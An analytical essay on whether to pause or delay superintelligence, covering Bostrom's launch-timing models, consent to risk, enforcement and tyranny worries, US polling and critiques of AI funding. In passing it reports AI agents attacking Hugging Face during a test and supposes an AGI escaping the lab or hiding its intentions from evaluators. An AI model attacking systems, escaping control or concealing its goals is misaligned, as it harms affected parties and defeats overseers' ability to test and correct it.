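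The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it has little to do with most proposals for a halt. Even Scher and colleagues want their halt to end eventually.

Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. Before the launch, people die at a constant annual rate m₀, and after a successful launch at a much lower rate m₁. The initial chance of catastrophe is p₀, and safety work removes a fixed fraction g of whatever danger remains each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

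t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula recommends waiting about eight months.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, people should wait 1.7 years, because most of the danger is soon gone. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years. If it falls by 1% a year, they should launch at once, because too many would die waiting for a small improvement.

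Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The table gives the best delay when safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year.

| Version of the model | Danger starts at 20% | Danger starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
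| Also, each extra year of life matters a little less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years favors a longer wait before launch because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away. If those centuries count for less, dying soon in a failed launch looks worse by comparison. But when life after launch is much better as well as longer, discounting begins to favor a shorter wait, since waiting also postpones the better life.

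In the last version of the model, if the risk starts at 50%, the recommended wait is 8.4 years, and the launch then still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Under the model's assumptions, this is a good bet for people now alive, because another year of safety work would no longer make up for that year's deaths.

### How many people die while waiting

The model's death rate is much too high for short delays. A rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the real figure. A constant death rate can match either the 40 years that people have left on average or the share of people who will die this year, but not both, because the world's population is fairly young and most of its deaths are decades away. Bostrom matches the 40 years, but this year's share matters more for a delay of a few years.

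If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 0.7% lengthens the best wait under his own formula from eight months to 12 years. That rate is slightly too low, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but at 1% the wait is still nearly nine years. The level of danger below which launching immediately is best falls from about 19% to between 6% and 8%.

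Smaller medical gains have a similar effect. If life expectancy after the launch were 60 years instead of 1,400, the optimal wait under the formula would be almost 11 years, even with Bostrom's original death rate.

So his finding that the best delays are usually modest is not very robust, but the general pattern holds. If the danger starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about those now alive should launch at once, even at the lower death rate. A supporter of a long halt who accepts this way of counting has to argue that the danger is high or that safety work would be fast.

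### Pausing late instead of now

Bostrom's more elaborate models support a pause later, but not now. He divides the time before launch into the period before anyone has AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) and the period when somebody has it but has not deployed it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

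If the initial danger is 20%, the best pause in that scenario lasts 1.3 years. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years and people could speed up its development, the best course in the model is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

He may well be right that a year of research on the real system is worth more than a year of research on its predecessors. But he assumes the rates, and he also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. If an AGI could escape from the laboratory while researchers were studying it, building it sooner would also bring the danger sooner.

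A late pause also has to be possible when the time comes. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals. A 1.3-year pause would therefore need an agreement between rivals, and he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Peter Barnett's work on enforcement suggests that such an agreement may be harder to reach after several more years of better training methods and more chips, so following the first half of Bostrom's slogan could make the second half impossible.

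Bostrom's models also suggest that a pause works better if its end depends on evidence rather than a fixed date, provided that whoever is in charge acts on that evidence. When he adds safety tests with informative but imperfect results, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and rises from 3.9 years to 5.1 in another, and people do better on average in both.

Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they might prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors might do the same.

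### Counting people who do not exist yet

All these calculations leave out future generations. They take what philosophers call a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of particular people, here those who already exist. An "impersonal" view also counts people who might or might not come into existence. Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

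That conclusion rests on a comparison of expected losses. If civilisation could last a billion years at its full size, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. On this view, the 60 million people who die each year still matter, but they are a tiny part of the total.

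Even someone who counts every future person should not wait forever, because something else might destroy civilisation first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background danger against the danger from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks.

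The next table compares the two ways of counting when the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The background risk of 0.1% a year is invented.

| Main cost of a year's delay | Launch when the danger falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.7% of people now alive die (the present death rate) | 6% | 12 years |
| A 0.1% chance that something else ends civilisation (counting all future people) | 1% | 29 years |

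Most people probably hold a view somewhere between these extremes, and even modest concern for the future changes the answer. A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* re-ran its simplest timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. When the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By then the danger has fallen to about 6%, and after the sacrifice people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

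Other readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One defended the paper by citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if those now alive led happy lives. The second argument seems stronger.

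Defenders of the birth-rate argument would say that people's actions are better evidence of what they value than what horrifies them. But people can have fewer children and still want humanity to continue, and they need only moderate concern for its future to accept a 10% sacrifice.

Another comment pointed out that the simplest version of the model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, even though it leaves some people to carry on. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He also said that he endorses the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible mixture, not as the whole truth.

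In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally be more willing to hurry, because they have less time to wait for a cure. But Häggström, who is 58, sees AI as the main threat to his reaching 65. Someone who thinks the danger is high but falling over time can want a delay for purely selfish reasons.

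### What existing AI could provide in the meantime

The most detailed recent case for a long delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as having the world ready when superintelligence comes.

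If superintelligence would have ended nearly all deaths in 2030, around 600 million people would die because of a ten-year delay, a little over 7% of those now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from superintelligence from 10% to below about 3%, or from 50% to below about 46%. If the risk in 2030 were less than 7%, no amount of safety progress could justify a ten-year delay. The plan therefore makes most sense to people who think, as its designers do, that the default course is very dangerous.

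The group's economic argument is that the benefits of AI depend on a delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people who want growth and abundance have to avoid the risks. The group's pacing proposals keep existing models in service, so doctors, engineers and drug researchers could keep finding uses for them during the delay.

It is hard to say how much this would make up for the loss. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, had not seen a great analysis of the question. He suggests imagining that anyone can use and adapt the best models of 2026 for free, but nobody may train much better ones, and asking what people would lose each year. The answer could differ a lot between medicine and software. If existing models helped doctors prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about 54 million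 deaths instead of 60 million. That would save about 6 million people but change the break-even only slightly.

A breakthrough against ageing would change it far more. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to survive that long. He thinks it unlikely that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. He does not estimate the chance of such a breakthrough, although few numbers would affect his conclusion more.

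Barnett and colleagues expect much less from a world that stops at AI assistants, because they think the great advances will come from automating the industries that produce innovation. Some people who favour slower progress expect existing kinds of AI alone to raise growth above 5% a year. At 5%, output would grow by about 63% in a decade, far short of the nearly fourteenfold increase that believers in full automation hope for. If those believers are right, stopping at assistants would delay most of the economic benefit, though extinction would be permanent.

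Waiting can also weaken defences. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the need to protect people from other AI systems is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is strong against a pause by one company, because attackers could use its rivals' newer models. It is weaker against a halt that covers everyone, because the attackers' models would mostly stop improving too, though attackers could still find new ways to misuse the old ones.

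In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes faster innovation, examined the case for pacing AI development. IFP warns that governments should not decide lightly to slow AI, because more capable AI could bring faster growth and new cures. It finds the risks of automated AI research plausible but hard to measure, and says that whether pacing is a good response depends on how governments carry it out. The report therefore leaves open whether pacing would do more good than harm.

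IFP proposes conditional pacing. Analysts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the AI that already exists. AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. The institute also argues that doing nothing could be more harmful, because a frightened public might demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres, which would slow useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

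For now it recommends only measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks turned out to be small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would test ways of verifying what AI chips are doing. None of these measures would postpone a cure, so the argument about lives lost to delay applies only once a government decides to slow the research itself. By then, better measurements of the danger would make the break-even point much easier to judge.

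## Consent, coercion and public opinion

A break-even calculation leaves out whether a company may risk other people's lives without their permission, and whether a government may use force to stop it.

### Risk without consent

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Common Dreams reported. Evan Hubinger, who helps to lead Anthropic's alignment research, called the risk from present models low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If people like Hubinger are right, there is a simple argument that AI companies are violating other people's rights:

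1. Developing superintelligence exposes everyone to a substantial risk of death.
2. Hardly any of those people have agreed to the risk, and none of them can avoid it.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a substantial risk of death without their agreement.
4. So developers should stop until people agree or the risk is small, and governments may make them stop.

The word "substantial" matters, because nobody could live by a rule against every risk that others haven't agreed to. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people under flight paths. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be for imposing it not to violate anyone's rights, and he found no principled threshold. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking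 that works to her advantage. For example, pedestrians put up with some danger from cars and in return get ambulances and deliveries.

Air travel easily passes Hansson's test. Passengers choose to fly, and between 2018 and 2022 about one died for every 13.7 million boardings. People on the ground don't choose the risk, but estimates of an American's yearly chance of being killed there by a crashing aircraft range from one in 100 million to one in ten million. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, at least 100,000 times that risk.

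Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, tolerates a risk of death of at most one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear it for society's benefit. AI would meet that limit only if its danger were below about 0.1% over the decade. Someone can therefore reject the argument's first premise if they think the danger is one in a million, but not if they think it is 1%, which many people in this debate would call optimistic.

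One weakness of the comparison is that air safety figures come from counting crashes, whereas forecasts of extinction are opinions. But this uncertainty doesn't help the developers' case much, because regulators normally expect the owner of a dangerous plant to show that it is safe before starting it up.

A better objection is that the gamble might be in the interest of most people now alive, even at a 10% risk, if Bostrom is right that superintelligence could add centuries to the average life. But that wouldn't justify imposing it on people who don't consent, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would probably do her good.

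Unlike surgery, superintelligence cannot be offered to one person at a time. If one person's refusal were enough to block it, one person's refusal should arguably be enough to block a halt too, since someone dying of cancer might not agree to wait. Supporters of a halt can reply that a dying patient may take an experimental drug herself but has no right to a treatment that might kill her neighbours. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us who should decide for everyone. Nobody can get the consent of all eight billion people, so the most that anyone can reasonably demand on grounds of consent is a legitimate public decision.

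### The worry about tyranny

A halt would also impose losses on people who had not agreed to it. Nozick thought that people forbidden to do something because it might harm others should be compensated (his example was an epileptic forbidden to drive). A government that accepted this would owe compensation to the owners of idle data centres, which is a reason to expect a halt to be expensive but not to think it wrong.

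Limits on research raise a harder problem, because a law against publishing better training methods would probably be challenged under the First Amendment. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought such a challenge against American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, and a federal court ruled that source code was a form of speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, although it later withdrew its opinion.

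Matthew Barnett, who went on to co-found Mechanize, made the best-known case against a long halt in 2023. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date, and he warned that a short pause could turn into one of these. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out. A pause until developers "prove" their systems safe might never end either, because an AI could hide its intentions and nobody knows how to rule that out. His argument about enforcement goes like this:

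1. A country that broke the halt could become immensely rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for defecting are much smaller, so a lasting halt would probably need a world government.
2. Training keeps getting cheaper. Barnett guessed that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade.
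3. Authorities would then have to watch individuals and suppress research that people now regard as free speech.
4. So a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

To illustrate the last step, Barnett quoted Bostrom's description of a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and officers monitor the recordings. Barnett was uncertain about this conclusion and said he would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that it was. He also worried that the damage would outlast the halt, since the political culture of eastern Germany still differs from that of the west decades after reunification.

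In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that an effective global pause was unlikely, and that the institutions enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. These objections partly weaken each other, because if governments are unlikely to enforce a long halt, they are also unlikely to become tyrannical by enforcing one.

Supporters of a halt reply that enforcement can be narrow. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that governments could regulate the few companies that supply advanced chips and leave everyone else alone. It adds that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would stop frontier development because China is far behind. That was more plausible a few years ago, before the gap narrowed to months. A contributor to a discussion of *AI pause* argued that Covid lockdowns became unpopular because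 they disrupted everyone's lives, whereas hardly anyone would notice a pause in AI research.

Others replied to Barnett that global totalitarianism is extremely unlikely, and that people and states would abandon a halt rather than accept it. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies, and that Hitler, Stalin and Mao ran some of the most influential states of the last century. His examples show that tyranny is common, but they are weaker evidence that a halt would cause it, because none of those regimes arose from controls on a technology.

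The strength of the tyranny objection depends mainly on how long the halt lasts. During a halt of a few years, inspectors would mostly watch data centres and perhaps some thousands of researchers, which would be intrusive for the researchers but far from a police state. For a halt of many decades, Barnett's argument is strong, because dangerous training might eventually need only ordinary computers. If people would rather end the halt than accept surveillance of ordinary computers, they would keep their freedom, but a permanent ban would fail.

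Continuing to build AI might also lead to tyranny. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, says he left the company and turned down offers from its competitors because these laboratories are concentrating power. Someone who cares mainly about liberty therefore has to compare the danger from the inspectors with the danger from whoever controls a superintelligence.

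### Force against countries that refuse

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a large computing cluster built by a country outside the agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later stressed that he meant force by states under a treaty, not violence by individuals.

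His reasoning follows from his premise. If a training run would almost certainly kill everyone, including the people bombing it, nearly any war is better. With less extreme premises the argument quickly gets weaker. Suppose that intelligence agencies are 50% sure a site is training a forbidden model, that such a model would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity. Destroying the site removes a 5% risk of extinction. Counting only people now alive, that is worth it if the chance of starting the war is below 20%. If the model would have only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the limit falls to 2%, and an attack on a nuclear power could easily exceed that. (Counting future generations raises both limits, because people would probably survive a nuclear war.)

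The argument from consent also counts against Yudkowsky's proposal. The people whom a nuclear war would kill have not agreed to that risk, just as they have not agreed to the risk from AI. States sometimes endanger bystanders to prevent something worse, but they need good evidence that the worse outcome would happen, and intelligence about hidden weapons programmes has often been wrong.

Bertrand Russell's example is a warning about using threats to prevent a predicted catastrophe. He had been famous as a pacifist, but between 1945 and 1948 he argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, because he expected annihilation otherwise. It has not happened, though partly through luck, and he later changed his mind.

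### "If we do not build it, others will"

In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, says of competition with China that the United States could surely do better than "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". Companies use the same reasoning about each other.

The certainty that rivals would build superintelligence does not excuse a company for building it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a relevant example in 1969. Jones decides to do something terrible and does it. Unknown to him, Black was standing by to force him if he hesitated. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he is still to blame, because he did it for his own reasons and Black never interfered. If the certainty about rivals excused each company, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible for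 something they had all chosen to do.

The argument that someone else will do the work anyway is more serious as a justification. Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would pursue it more eagerly. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which seems to tell George to take the job. Many people think George is morally free to refuse, but it's hard to deny that his replacement's eagerness is relevant.

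A careful AI company can make George's argument. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of winning the race, and the risk of catastrophe is 8% if it wins and 12% if any rival does. The overall risk is 11.2%. If the company quits and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 12%. But its departure might slow the race, and if that cut the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points, quitting would be better. So the case for staying is incomplete without an estimate of how much the company's presence speeds up its rivals.

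In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AI transforming the world within a few years at more than 10%, and thought that even decades might not be enough to prepare. If it were up to him, the whole world would pause, but he was less sure about a "partial pause". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, says that no single company or country can solve the problem.

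One company can stop adding to the danger, though Wolfe is right that it cannot remove it. Whether it has a duty to stop depends on how strictly one interprets rights. On a strict view, the careful company may not impose an 8% risk of death on everyone just because a rival would impose 12%. If only results matter, it should keep developing advanced AI as long as doing so makes catastrophe less likely. On either view, the company loses its justification once a halt can be enforced on everyone. A company that says it races only because others do should therefore support such a halt and accept inspections that would let its rivals trust it.

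### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times in October 2026, 64% of adults said so, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%, in February. A mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it completely.

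The answers vary much more when pollsters ask what anyone should do about it. Some of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the result. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* presents a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette, and a longer analysis from Future of Life Institute (2025) gives details. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the bill from Sanders and Casar. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used volunteers from online panels, which is less reliable than random sampling, but AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the exact questions.

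News organisations and a university paid for the other polls. They include Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may be the most useful, because respondents could choose between slowing AI development and pausing it. The breakdown comes from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the sample size comes from 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

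| Pollster and date | Published by | Sample (US) | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Beacon and Shaw, Dec 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
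| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Same poll | AI Policy Institute | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
| Same poll | AI Policy Institute | Same | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, Sept 2026 | Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI plus a ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
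| Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026 | The Straits Times | 1,277 adults | Is slowing AI a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, Sept 2026 | El Balad | 1,202 adults | Pause, slow down, keep the present pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

### How the wording changes the answer

A ban on more powerful AI systems got 63% support from voters when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was safety standards. In both questions the ban was really a pause, since companies could build such systems once research had proved them safe. Most voters seem to prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, so a campaigner who quotes only the 63% is misleading people.

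Opponents of a halt shouldn't rely too much on the 21% either. The standards option included guardrails to prevent AI "from evading human control", and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for superintelligence, so people may have chosen something that isn't available. Of the same voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, which in practice might mean a halt. That figure is probably somewhat high, because people tend to agree with statements when pollsters present no argument against them.

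More people support a pause when a poll doesn't also offer slowing down as an option. About two-thirds supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress polls, but only 30% chose one from Quinnipiac's four options, while 77% wanted to either slow or pause AI. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both cite the Quinnipiac poll truthfully. The Data for Progress question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so it can't show how many people would support either alone.

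Poll questions about the danger vary in the same way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In October, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. The two results are compatible, because it's reasonable to worry about a disaster one thinks unlikely.

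Support also weakens when pollsters mention other countries. After hearing arguments on both sides, including that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute wanted shared safety standards with other countries and 26% did not. Shared standards are a much weaker measure than a treaty to stop development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said competing with China was important, although 81% put safety ahead of leading the race in innovation.

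### What a majority can license

A lasting majority can justify ordinary laws, and a ban on large training runs could be one of them. Legislatures already forbid dangerous uses of private property, and courts could protect the people affected by a ban. But if enforcing a halt meant searching homes without a warrant or bombing a data centre abroad, it would need further justification, even if 80% of Americans supported it.

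Americans cannot consent for anyone else. They are about 4% of the people whom a worldwide halt would bind or an American superintelligence might kill. The other 96% would have grounds to object if the United States imposed either the halt or the risk on them, though a treaty that their own governments had signed would answer much of the objection to a halt.

Supporters of a halt who appeal to polls also have to accept that public opinion could change. If 60% of people wanted to launch a superintelligence in 2035, the argument from individual consent would still count against the launch, because the other 40% had not agreed to it, but an argument from majority opinion would not. The Future of Life Institute partly accepts this in its call for a prohibition, which includes strong public support among the conditions for lifting the ban.

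For now, the polls are better evidence that the public has not approved the risk the companies are taking than that it supports any particular halt. Only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted faster development, and 14% wanted the present pace. But none of these polls told people how much a halt would cost, how long it would delay medicine or how much surveillance it would require, and support might fall once they knew. A legislature would have much better authority to impose a halt if it had debated these consequences than if it relied on a poll.

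## Human flourishing and posthuman development

Some critics object to the purpose of advanced AI more than to its dangers. They think money, talent and attention that should go to human flourishing (health, education, decent work and some say over one's own life) are going to posthuman development, which means making enhanced or artificial beings far more capable than present people. They have made this complaint about the companies racing to build superintelligence, the campaigners who want to stop those companies, and people who would use a halt to make humans smarter.

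### The race as a posthuman project

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case against the race to build advanced AI in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits. Effective altruists use calculation to try to do the most good, and some became longtermists after calculating how many people might live in the far future.

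Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres that traces transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human "stock" by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that people from the seven TESCREAL movements made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a goal and paid for much of the early work. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no defined job. In their view, marginalised people suffer most from the resulting harms, and the race to build AGI uses up resources that they need.

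Gebru and Torres are right about some of the links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. But an idea with eugenicist origins can still be right, and several early campaigners for birth control were eugenicists too. DAIR Institute's *The TESCREAL Bundle* makes the more serious charge that racism, ableism and similar attitudes are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. (Gebru founded the institute.) One piece of evidence is an internal scoring system, described by the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, in which a person with an average IQ lost points. That is ugly, but it is evidence about one group's practices, not about everyone who builds AI.

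Early funding is stronger evidence. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and he also backed DeepMind, whose founders approached him after a conference on the singularity. Companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year or so.

These donors and investors helped start the race, but they matter much less now. Anthropic's $704 million is less than 1% of what it raised on the stock market in November 2026, and most buyers presumably wanted a profit. Even if every transhumanist left the industry, the commercial and military reasons for racing would remain.

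Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in *Asterisk*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who would bomb a data centre to prevent a training run, and people who want superintelligence as soon as possible. Torres argues in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that both camps want a future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That disagreement matters much more than the shared vision to a government deciding whether to permit a training run, though the vision may matter more to a historian of ideas.

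In one example, investors turned away from a human need because of general AI. Lesan AI, a startup, makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models performed poorly in those languages. This is a single company's account from 2023, and newer models may translate better. Still, supporting the objection requires evidence like this, which shows who lost the money and what they would have done with it.

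In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru recommends small models for specific tasks, built by local organisations that look after their own data and share tools. A halt would probably not affect that work. The MIRI draft treaty, for instance, would not regulate training runs below 10²² FLOP, but it would ban the giant general models she objects to. So she has some reason to welcome a halt even if she distrusts the people who propose one.

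### Comparing the money

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. According to Torres, 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty, which means they lack several basic things such as schooling and clean water. The planned investment equals about $560 for each of these people.

Only part of the $725 billion is spending on posthuman development, even on a generous definition, because the figure covers all of the four companies' capital investment, including warehouses, and data centres that run existing models or store people's photographs. Spending on AI safety and on campaigns for a halt is harder to add up because companies do much of the safety work themselves and do not report it separately, but some individual gifts give a sense of the scale.

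| Gift or grant | Amount | How long the four companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute | Over $1.6 million | About 1 minute |
| Musk Foundation to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | $4.2 million | 3 minutes |
| Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 4 minutes |
| Vitalik Buterin to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | About $665 million on paper | 8 hours |

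PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports the Musk Foundation's gift and calls the foundation the institute's largest listed donor that year. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more, but in tokens that nobody could have sold quickly at their listed price. Even if all safety work and campaigning cost $2 billion a year, that would be less than 0.3% of what the four companies planned to invest.

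AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that works mainly on present harms from automated systems, objects in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Their resources may well be large compared with those of groups like AlgorithmWatch, but they are not large compared with the AI industry's.

Money given for safety has sometimes funded the race to build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, run by effective altruists, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Bankman-Fried's investment helped build a frontier company that presents itself as unusually careful. This use of safety money is probably a better ground for complaint than the size of the budgets.

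The critics' argument is strongest when applied to charity, because a donor who cares about both AI and malaria might buy mosquito nets instead, while a company that cancelled a data centre would not. Preventing a death through the best malaria programmes costs very roughly $5,000, so Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for AI Safety could have saved about 1,000 people. Counting only people now alive, the grant did as much good if it reduced the chance of human extinction by about one in eight million (1,000 divided by 8.2 billion). A donor could therefore find the grant reasonable without caring about posthumans or any other future people. However, nobody can measure such a small change, and the grant could have increased the risk if it accidentally sped up the AI race.

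### Where the money would go under a halt

If governments banned frontier training tomorrow, none of the $725 billion would automatically go to clinics or schools. The companies would probably keep investing in data centres to run existing models. They might return some of the rest to shareholders, who would look for the next most profitable investment, and they would also borrow less. A hardwired pause might even require more investment for a few years, because its designers want to replace most of the world's training-capable chips.

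Public money is also hard to redirect. In 1993, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge physics experiment. Scientists in other fields had hoped to receive its budget but were disappointed.

Freeing people and materials is a more promising route. Data centres compete with hospitals and housing for electricity, builders and engineers, so building fewer data centres would make all three cheaper. A researcher who could no longer train frontier models might work on drug discovery. Time quotes Gebru's worry that young computer scientists feel they have to follow the path set by the big companies, and a halt would make that path less attractive. This benefit is real but hard to direct, since some researchers would go to hedge funds instead.

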